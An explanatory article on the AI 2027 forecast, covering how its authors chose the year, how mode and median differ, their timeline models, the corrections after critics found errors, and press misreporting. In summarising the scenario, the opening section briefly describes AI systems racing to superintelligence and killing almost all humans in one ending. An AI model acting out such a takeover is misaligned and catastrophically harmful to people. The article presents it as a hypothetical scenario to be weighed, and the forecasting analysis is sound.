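# How the authors of AI 2027 answer the charge that missed dates refute them

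## What AI 2027 predicted and how its date was chosen

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of the near future of artificial intelligence, backed by numerical forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American company automates programming early in 2027, uses the resulting systems for its own AI research, and by about the end of the year has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and AI systems kill almost all humans in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months, changes how it builds AI, and ends up with systems that do what humans want.

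Critics say that if 2027 ends without a superhuman programmer or superintelligence, the forecast in AI 2027 will be false, its authors will be refuted, and other warnings about AI will lose credibility too. As of early December 2026, the first of the story's big milestones isn't due until March 2027. Whether this objection would succeed depends on what AI 2027 actually forecast, which the title alone doesn't make clear.

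Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024, left in a public dispute, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. He had written a similar post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) counts export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs among that post's successes, and concedes that the post also got many things wrong. Lifland is a competitive forecaster at the top of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean, then a student at Harvard, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. According to the AI Futures Project, these four wrote the content, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it to make it engaging.

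### The dates in the story

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in practice. For this stage, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict scores of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability. By late 2025 a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacentres and has trained Agent-1, a model particularly good at helping with AI research. Each model then helps to build its successor. The scenario tracks this with a multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress (better training methods, not extra computing power) than its researchers would without AI.

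| Date in the story | System | Level of ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Quick at well-specified coding problems, poor at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research | about 50 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast. AI 2027 attributes this to coding labour soon meeting diminishing returns and to people still having to choose which experiments to run. It estimates that this fourfold speedup roughly doubles the overall pace of AI progress, since algorithms account for about half of that progress and computing power for the rest.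 In September, Agent-4 removes the dependence on people, and OpenBrain is then limited by the computing power it needs for experiments.

Agent-5 follows in November, so far beyond the best human researchers that comparison is rather pointless, and by December senior officials in Washington are consulting it daily. This is why the scenario is said to have superintelligence by the end of 2027. Alexander gave the slightly looser date of "by early 2028" in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post in which he announced the project.

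The authors considered the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power and benchmark scores. Their median guess was roughly one year for the advance during 2027 from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything. They thought this progress might plausibly go five times slower or faster. At the slow end of that range, an advance that began on schedule in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2031.

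### Milestones, modes and medians

In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder (SC) by what a company could do with 5% of its computing budget. The company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An AI that wrote all of a company's software at an ordinary human pace would therefore not qualify. Coding here includes setting up experiments but not deciding which ones are worthwhile.

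A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Agent-4 is the story's SAR. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the authors use it as their working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since December 2025 they have mostly forecast a weaker coding milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an AC as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That definition doesn't require the AI to outpace or outnumber human engineers by a set multiple, so a company could well have an AC before it has a superhuman coder. "Takeoff" is the period from full automation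 of coding to superintelligence.

The argument over the title also depends on some elementary statistics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster spreads the chance of an event over the coming years as follows.

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 14% | 44% |
| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
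| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031 | 6% | 68% |
| Later or never | 32% | – |

The mode, or modal year, is the year with the highest probability, here 2027. (The 32% in the last row covers many years, and the example assumes that none of them reaches 2027's 18%.) The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The running total is 44% at the end of 2028 and 54% a year later, so the median falls in 2029. An 80% interval runs from the date when the total reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. Here it starts late in 2026 and ends at an unstated date after 2031, if it ends at all. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still be 70% confident that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

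Forecasts of when a technology will be invented often have a long tail of late dates, because the invention cannot arrive before today but may take decades. The most likely date, or mode, is then earlier than the median.

"Most likely" is harder to define for a whole story than for a single date, a difficulty Lifland discussed with Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it will not happen. A writer who always follows the best guess will never include it, although it is more likely than not to happen at least once within 23 months. The same is true of delays. Each particular setback may be improbable while at least one is close to certain, so a story built from likely steps tends to move too fast. Lifland said that the team aimed for the most likely answer on the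 large questions, including timing, and accepted that many of the details would be improbable.

### How the authors arrived at 2027

When Lifland and Kokotajlo began the first draft in January 2024, they set it in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo lowered his median from 2029 to 2027 in December 2022 and kept it there until January 2025.

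Kokotajlo's reasons in 2024 were partly intuitive. As Lifland recalled them to Filan, AI systems already seemed very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, the ability to make progress over many steps, notice mistakes and change course. Developers had not yet scaled up training for that ability by much, and Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark on which AI, if trends continued, would still fall short of the maximum score after 2027, or perhaps even after 2026. Neither reason supports a particular year very precisely. AI can reach the maximum score on a benchmark long before it can automate the job the benchmark imitates, and roughly this worry later changed his mind.

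Lifland, who wrote most of the first draft, had a median forecast of 2038 for AGI in January 2024. The story used Kokotajlo's date because the authors meant it to express the lead author's view, not an average of the team's. Lifland has said that he preferred one person having the final say to design by committee.

In February 2025, about two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He attributed the change mostly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a forecaster who worked on the supplement but not on the scenario. They argued that gaps remain between a top score on a research benchmark and real work inside an AI company. Kokotajlo added that a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions too.

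The team kept the story set in 2027. They had already worked on it for more than a year, and Lifland told Filan that moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have been a large job. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten at the time that they kept 2027 "because it's still [Kokotajlo's] modal prediction" and because changing it would be annoying. Kokotajlo has since said that a one-year delay would not have changed the story's implications, and that the team would have rewritten it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible.

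The authors first chose 2027 because it was one author's median forecast, and they kept it as his mode after his median changed. The mode was therefore not the original reason for choosing the year. But Alexander published the distinction between mode and median with the scenario, before any of its dates could have passed, so the authors did not invent it to excuse a late forecast.

For the first seven months, a reader who skipped the notes and supplements could easily have taken the title for the date by which the authors expected AGI. The opening of the website calls the story "our best guess", and Kokotajlo says the first footnote, attached to that sentence, noted his later median. The PDF edition has a different foreword and lacks that footnote. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add an explanation to the foreword itself until 22 November 2025, when a new paragraph said that 2027 had been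 their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

### What each author expected in April 2025

Kokotajlo's forecast was the closest to the year in the title. His median for the superhuman coder was early 2028, and Lifland has put Kokotajlo's probability for that milestone by the end of 2027 at nearly 50%. *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement, quotes Kokotajlo confirming in August 2025 that his median at publication had been 2028.

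Lifland's median forecast was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for TED-AI. These dates were later than those from the forecasting models he had helped build, because he allowed for the chance that the models were wrong. When drafting began, his AGI forecast and Kokotajlo's were eleven years apart. By publication the gap was three years, mostly because Lifland had changed his forecast. In June 2025 he still put the probability of AGI by 2027 at about 15–20%.

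Alexander published no exact year, but placed himself among the team members whose median forecasts fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested that readers treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

Neither Larsen nor Dean seems to have published a personal figure from that time. Lifland did tell a critic that all the scenario's authors had a modal year of roughly 2027 for the superhuman coder and gave it at least about a 20% chance of arriving by then, but this is a colleague's informal summary and doesn't give Larsen's or Dean's median. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on LessWrong, concluded that nobody associated with the project expected things to move as fast as they do in the story, with the possible exception of Jurkovic. Even Jurkovic's median for the superhuman coder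 was 2028 in the table that Lifland and Jurkovic published.

These percentages are also too high as odds on the scenario itself. They are for a superhuman coder arriving at any time up to the end of 2027, whereas the scenario has one by March and superintelligence about nine months later. An author who gave the coder 20% must have given the full timetable less. How much less is hard to say, because the two steps are not independent. Lifland explained to Filan that if automating coding takes little more computing power and few new ideas, the rest of the way to superintelligence probably takes less as well, so an early superhuman coder would be a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

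## The wide spread of the superhuman coder forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic built two simulation models to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, then adjusted the results by judgement. For each input, such as how fast AI is improving, the forecaster sets a range of plausible values. The program picks a random value from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median and 80% interval come from these dates, so wide input ranges produce a wide range of dates.

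### Extending the trend in time horizons

The simpler model uses the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% success rate and started from 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The arrival date then depends on how quickly horizons double and how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

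METR had found a doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. From 2024 onward, it found a doubling about every 3.5 months, but that estimate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

They were far less sure of the required horizon. Lifland's median was 10 years of working time, and his interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland and Jurkovic explain in an appendix that Lifland first guessed an AI would have to manage six-month projects of the kind AI companies do. He then raised the figure because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were often not experts and did not know the code. On problems from METR's own code, people new to the code took 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew it. Jurkovic's median was only a month and a half, partly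 because METR's human testers reached a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

The remaining choice is the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last ("superexponential" growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The argument for speeding up was that going from one-month to two-month projects takes little extra skill, and less than going from one-day to two-day projects. The table shows how much this choice matters, using the median doubling time of 4.5 months and no other adjustments.

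| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if doublings get 10% shorter | Months if constant | Months if 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 28 | 42 | 64 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

The two ends of Lifland's interval for the required horizon differ by a factor of 14,400. That range moves the date by only 13 months if doublings keep getting shorter, but by 25 years if they keep getting longer. The early part of the forecast therefore comes largely from the superexponential runs, where doublings shorten, and the long tail comes from runs that combine a long required horizon with slow or slowing growth. The figures in the table are also proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time of 9 months would double each of them.

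The model also adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, with a median of 4 months and an interval from two weeks to 30 months. It subtracts about a month because companies have better systems internally than they sell. Finally, it speeds up progress as AI increasingly helps with AI research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. Because of this last adjustment, progress accelerates in calendar time even in the runs with "constant" doubling.

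### Adding gaps after a benchmark

Lifland gave significantly more weight to the other model, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven problems and counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, about their estimate of the best human's score after eight hours. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but Lifland's interval for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

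An AI that saturates RE-Bench may still be a poor engineer, because the benchmark's problems are short, need little knowledge of existing code, and let the AI check its score at any time. The forecasters therefore estimated how long AI would take to acquire each missing ability, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap to cross | Lifland: median (80% interval) | FutureSearch: median (80% interval) |
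|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague goals, no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

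The medians add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. They disagree most about work without ready-made tests. Lifland suspected that an AI able to finish month-long projects with such tests would need little more to cope without them. But he admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. Because of that doubt, his interval for this gap runs from under a month to almost four years.

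Two features of the simulation lengthen the tail further. The gaps are correlated, so a run with one long gap tends to have others, and the delays don't average out. The model also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may struggle to keep raising their spending, and slows the growth of the human research workforce if no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028. Runs that don't produce a superhuman coder in the early years therefore tend to produce one much later.

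### The results and the May 2025 revision

The table gives each median with its 80% interval in brackets.

| Forecast of the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, April 2025 | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
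| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

Only Lifland's column belongs to an author of the scenario, so the other two can't be counted as the scenario authors' own predictions.

Lifland revised both models in May 2025 after criticism from Peter Johnson, a reader who had gone through the code. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which on its own delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and by 8 months in the other. Lifland also made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. Overall, the time-horizon model's median moved 18 months later, to February 2029, and the other model's moved 15 months later, to March 2030.

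The modes moved less than the medians. In the time-horizon model, the most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, it was 2027 before the revision, and afterward 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely. A forecaster could therefore accept that the median had moved back by more than a year and still truthfully say that 2027 was the most likely year, or about tied for it.

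### How far a miss should move belief

Suppose a sceptic gave a superhuman coder a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a forecaster gave it 20%. If none arrives, the sceptic had given that outcome 99% and the forecaster 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds favouring the forecaster over the sceptic by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. A reader who started with even odds between the two should end up about 45% confident in the forecaster.

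For a forecaster who gave 50%, the ratio is 0.50/0.99, about 0.51, and the reader's confidence falls from 50% to about 34%. Kokotajlo's forecast was close to 50%, while Lifland attributed a minimum of roughly 20% to every author. A miss would therefore count appreciably against Kokotajlo but only a little against a colleague who gave 20%.

The arrival of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence. It would multiply the odds on the 20% forecaster by 20, raising the reader's confidence in that forecaster from 50% to about 95%. The sceptic risks more on this one date because the sceptic's prediction is more confident.

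A miss should also move the forecaster's own dates later, even without other news. In the invented distribution used earlier to explain the median, 70% of the probability lies after 2027. Once 2027 has passed without the event, the new median is the point that splits that 70% in half, so it moves from 2029 to 2031. This two-year shift follows from the original numbers, though a critic might suspect it is an excuse.

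Hardly any single date could refute a forecast whose interval runs from 2026 to after 2050, but someone who knew nothing about AI could produce an interval that wide. How much credit the forecast deserves depends on whether the models behind it were good.

### The critique of mid-2025

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models behind the superhuman coder forecast. In it, titotal argued that models people use for serious decisions should have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation", and that the time-horizon model had neither. Several different curves fitted METR's few data points about equally well, yet they gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never. Another of titotal's objections was that the simulation never used the RE-Bench curve, because the forecasters entered their own saturation dates instead.

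Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time. The full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025. The authors conceded several errors and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

The most consequential error was a bug in how the program increased AI's contribution to research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.87 times. The critic had exposed the problem by running the model backwards, which implied that AI tools had once made research slower than it would have been without them. Fixing this bug alone moved the median forecast nine months later.

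The authors also admitted that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons did not come from the model. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve and ran out of time to replace it. Kokotajlo and Alexander then cited new AI results close to that curve as modest support for their forecast. The authors apologised for the graph but said the mistake had understated their case, because the real model predicted slower growth in 2025 than the new results showed. They also said that they had used the fitted curve to inform their RE-Bench forecast but had not copied the forecast from it. They clarified the text and dropped the benchmark from their next model.

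Correcting everything that titotal and Johnson found, plus a few smaller problems, moved the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. This drop came from correcting mistakes and weak assumptions that outsiders could find within months, not from news about AI, and it is good evidence that nobody should have relied on the 55%.

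### The starting horizon and the shape of the curve

More fundamentally, Johnson and titotal both objected that the model's early dates barely depend on how capable AI is today. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, at which point the time horizon is infinite. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

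Tests of the whole simulation showed the same effect, but less strongly. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still around 2026. Lifland first cited the shift in the median as proof that the model responded to its starting point. He later agreed that the model's behaviour at very low starting horizons was probably wrong.

*Response to titotal's critique* gives a fuller defence. It argues that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This is a sensible way to use the model, and it resolves the nanosecond example. It also means that the 10% speed-up was a judgement about AI at one level of ability, based on very little data. One user of the code, whose post *The practical value of flawed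 models* praised the critique, had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero.

The authors instead said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the measure compares AI with people. A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some stage become faster than exponential. They added that very long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those skills should improve at all long tasks together.

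If one accepts the premise, this shows that doublings will eventually get shorter, but not that they were already getting shorter at a horizon of 15 minutes. The forecast for 2027 depends on the speed-up beginning early. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. An earlier footnote to the supplement, from April 2025, contains the stronger caveat that AI might never reach an infinite horizon as METR defines it.

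The authors still considered 2027 a serious possibility, with a probability of about 30% after all the corrections. Lifland estimated that the chance would exceed 10% even for someone who rejected superexponential growth entirely but accepted the other assumptions. They also noted that many researchers at AI companies considered such dates plausible. When titotal advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, they replied that such plans must cover the case where AI arrives soon. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, for whom even a 10% chance of AGI before graduation is worth considering.

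That argument is better than the original model because it needs only a modest probability and does not depend on the disputed curve. The critique also held that the published intervals were too narrow, and the authors partly agreed.

The corrections also undermined Lifland's published forecast less than they undermined his models. The corrected time-horizon model gave a date of November 2029, within about a year of his all-things-considered median of 2030, in which he had already allowed for errors in the models.

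## The replies to critics and the press, April 2025 to January 2026

In April 2025 a critic on the forum LessWrong called the name AI 2027 very odd. Its supplement gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, so the critic argued that if the forecasters were right, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed".

This objection accepts the forecast and concerns how people respond to a warning after its date has passed. In the invented distribution used earlier to explain the median, a forecaster who reaches 2028 without a superhuman coder should still expect a 54% chance that one will arrive within the next four years, but many people may have stopped listening by then.

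Lifland replied that only one of those medians came from a scenario author, and that 2027 was roughly every author's most likely year. If an author gives a substantial chance of the event happening by that year, he thought, it is unclear whether the story should follow the mode or the median. But he sympathised with the worry that the team could lose a lot of credibility if no superhuman coder arrived by 2027, and wrote that perhaps they should have set the story later.

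The critic had also called the scenario confident. When Lifland asked why, given its many caveats, the critic withdrew the word. The critic's objection was to the scenario's precision, since it told a single story about a single year. A forecaster can tell a precise story while thinking it improbable, and each added detail makes a story less probable, but readers tend to take detail as a sign of confidence.

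Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admired the scenario but predicted a backlash. Harms wrote that people would look back and find it too fast because some unlikely event, such as a war over Taiwan or drastic tariffs on chips, would have slowed progress. Harms expected the public to misunderstand this and wished the authors had put their warning somewhere more visible than a footnote.

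Harms also noted that AGI forecasts on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold then peaked around the end of 2027, with medians in 2031. AGI is a different milestone from a superhuman coder, so the comparison is loose. Still, those forecasters had independently put the most likely date several years before the median.

Lifland agreed that the team might have signalled its uncertainty more strongly, but he feared that more caveats would have made it less credible to readers outside LessWrong's circle, who are less used to caveats. He said the graph the team mainly circulated came from the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which had an earlier median than his own final forecast. The team had not had time to graph the final forecasts, and he thought this was perhaps a mistake.

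Later in 2025, Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that none of the scenario's more dramatic events would happen by the end of 2027. Lunt worried that in 2028 the public would take AI alignment about as seriously as it took the 2012 apocalypse theory in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern. He said the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer, or moved the story's dates once Kokotajlo's median changed to 2028. He added that they had expected far fewer readers and had spent most of their effort on attracting more.

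### Two meanings of "mode"

A reviewer of the scenario's early predictions wrote that the authors had always described it as faster than their mode. Lifland answered that it was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027–2028. Another reader objected that Kokotajlo seemed to use "mode" differently, for a story built by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next.

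The two meanings can give very different dates. Suppose a project has four independent steps. Each most likely takes 3 months but takes 6 on average, because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Adding up the most likely lengths gives 12 months for the project. But if the lengths follow a gamma distribution, a standard model of waiting times, the most likely total is 21 months, the median is 23, and the chance of finishing within 12 is only about 5%.

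Another commenter described an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely image is entirely black, yet almost every image produced this way is about half white.

Lifland said he meant only the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive. He said the most likely version of a whole story depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If one lists every specific goal an AI might have, good alignment could be the most likely single entry, even though some form of misalignment is more likely overall. So the authors first decided whether the AI would be misaligned, then picked a likely form of misalignment. Lifland described their method as a mix of choosing likely next events and checking that the whole trajectory seemed plausible.

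This is a good answer for the year, because the authors took 2027 from Kokotajlo's overall forecast and did not reach it by adding up optimistic steps. The objection does apply to how smoothly the story runs. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, then scrapped that draft and repeated the process, and a story written that way will usually leave out the kind of setback Harms had in mind.

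### How the medians lengthened

During the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI forecasts later. AI Futures Project published the history in January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
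| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the July change to corrections to the timelines model that followed outside criticism, and to what he called "downlift", presumably a reference to METR's finding that month that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. He changed his forecast again in November because of early results from the AI Futures Model, which replaced the two models of April 2025.

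By January, Lifland was adjusting the new model's results, moving the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, which shortened the gap between them by about three years. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out AI's effect on hardware research and on the wider economy.

Kokotajlo gave briefer reasons. In August he mentioned a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose view of timelines he broadly shared. In November he said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

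If a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does in the authors' graph, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months and Lifland's by three and a half. The medians moved mainly because both men changed their minds, in Lifland's case partly because his models contained errors. The passing of time explains very little of the shift, since neither had put much probability on AGI arriving in 2025.

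Over a longer period, however, both forecasts had mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 (a rough reconstruction from a 30% chance by 2040), about 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by that November. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. It was 2050 in July 2022 and 2035 in mid-2024, so when he moved it later in 2025, it returned to where it had been about eighteen months earlier. These changes don't fit a pattern of simply postponing the date whenever it came near.

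### The announcement of a postponement

Kokotajlo wrote on X in November 2025 that progress was slower. He added that the team's timelines had extended past 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, treated this as a retraction. He argued that American policy had been built around "an idea that was never grounded in a sound analysis of AI". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry about having been misled. He also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade.

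Marcus was right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved, by about two years since publication. But "postponed" is misleading, because Kokotajlo's median was not 2027 when the scenario came out. A median of around 2030 also makes "probably not this decade" only narrowly true, and it does not support Marcus's more confident claim that AGI is not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

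Marcus had earlier written that the scenario was conceivable but that events were far more likely to turn out differently. The authors could agree, since none of them thought the full story probable. They disagree with Marcus about how likely AGI is within a few years, and most of that disagreement remains after Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to 2030.

Kokotajlo replied that he had disclosed from the start, in interviews as well as in the footnote, that his median was later than 2027. He had mentioned it to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and told Ross Douthat, a columnist at the same paper, that his current guess was more like 2028. He wrote that he had not expected people to make such a big deal of the difference. After complaints that the footnote was hard to notice, the team moved it to the title, and later added the November note to the foreword.

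### The articles of January 2026

Newspapers reported on the AI Futures Model more than a month after that note was added. *The Guardian*, in an article that the *Irish Examiner* also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It then quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when *AI 2027* was published, which contradicts the article's "as opposed to 2027".

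*Inc.* made larger mistakes. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, superintelligence and the killing of humans both come later than that, and the killing happens in only one of the endings. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* was more sympathetic, but even it said Kokotajlo had called 2027 a "central estimate", which usually means a median or an average, when he had said that his estimate was later.

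AI Futures Project replied by listing errors in the articles. Several implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027. Several compared the mode of the old forecast, its single most likely date, with a date from the new model. That second date was the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of the simulated arrival dates. Articles also attributed the date displayed on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. The 2034 figure for superintelligence probably came from that website.

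The mistake greatly exaggerated the change. Going from 2027 to 2034 looks like a seven-year delay, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. AGI and superintelligence are different milestones, but the gap between them does not justify comparing one forecaster's mode with a result based on another forecaster's inputs.

The authors accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison of modes with medians wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They said other readers had been confused too, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. They also wrote to each publication's contact address, but only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

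### The year in the title

Some people who shared the authors' concerns also disliked the title. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that it had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Kokotajlo answered that the team had consulted Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted that his silence may have been an error.

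Kokotajlo then reported the results of an internal survey on the name. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". The team had defended keeping the story in 2027 partly by saying that rewriting it would take a lot of work, but leaving the year out of the title would have required no rewriting.

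The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the title would make little difference. In his view, few people will hold the exact year against the authors if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and if it is not, "AI 2029" would have served them no better. His second point is less convincing, because a later title would have given the forecast two more years before critics could declare it false, and judging by the authors' medians, those years were important.

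Lunt raised a stronger objection, arguing that the document already had enough disclaimers and that more would not help. In Lunt's view, its footnotes, statistics and polished presentation made it look far more certain than the disclaimers indicated. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a scenario feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does, and that its concreteness gives people something definite to disagree with. But that concreteness also makes it easy for readers to remember the date without the probability attached to it.

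Lifland made his most direct defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called it a bit disingenuous to use the most likely year when the medians were later. Lifland thought the most likely year was a fair choice as long as it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about using it. This range means that a forecaster should give at least about a 15% chance that the event happens by the chosen date, and at least about 15% that it happens later.

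By Lifland's test, 2027 was a fair date for the superhuman coder, given the authors' probabilities as he reported them. It was borderline for AGI, since his own probability was 15–20%, and the story's date for superintelligence may have failed the test.

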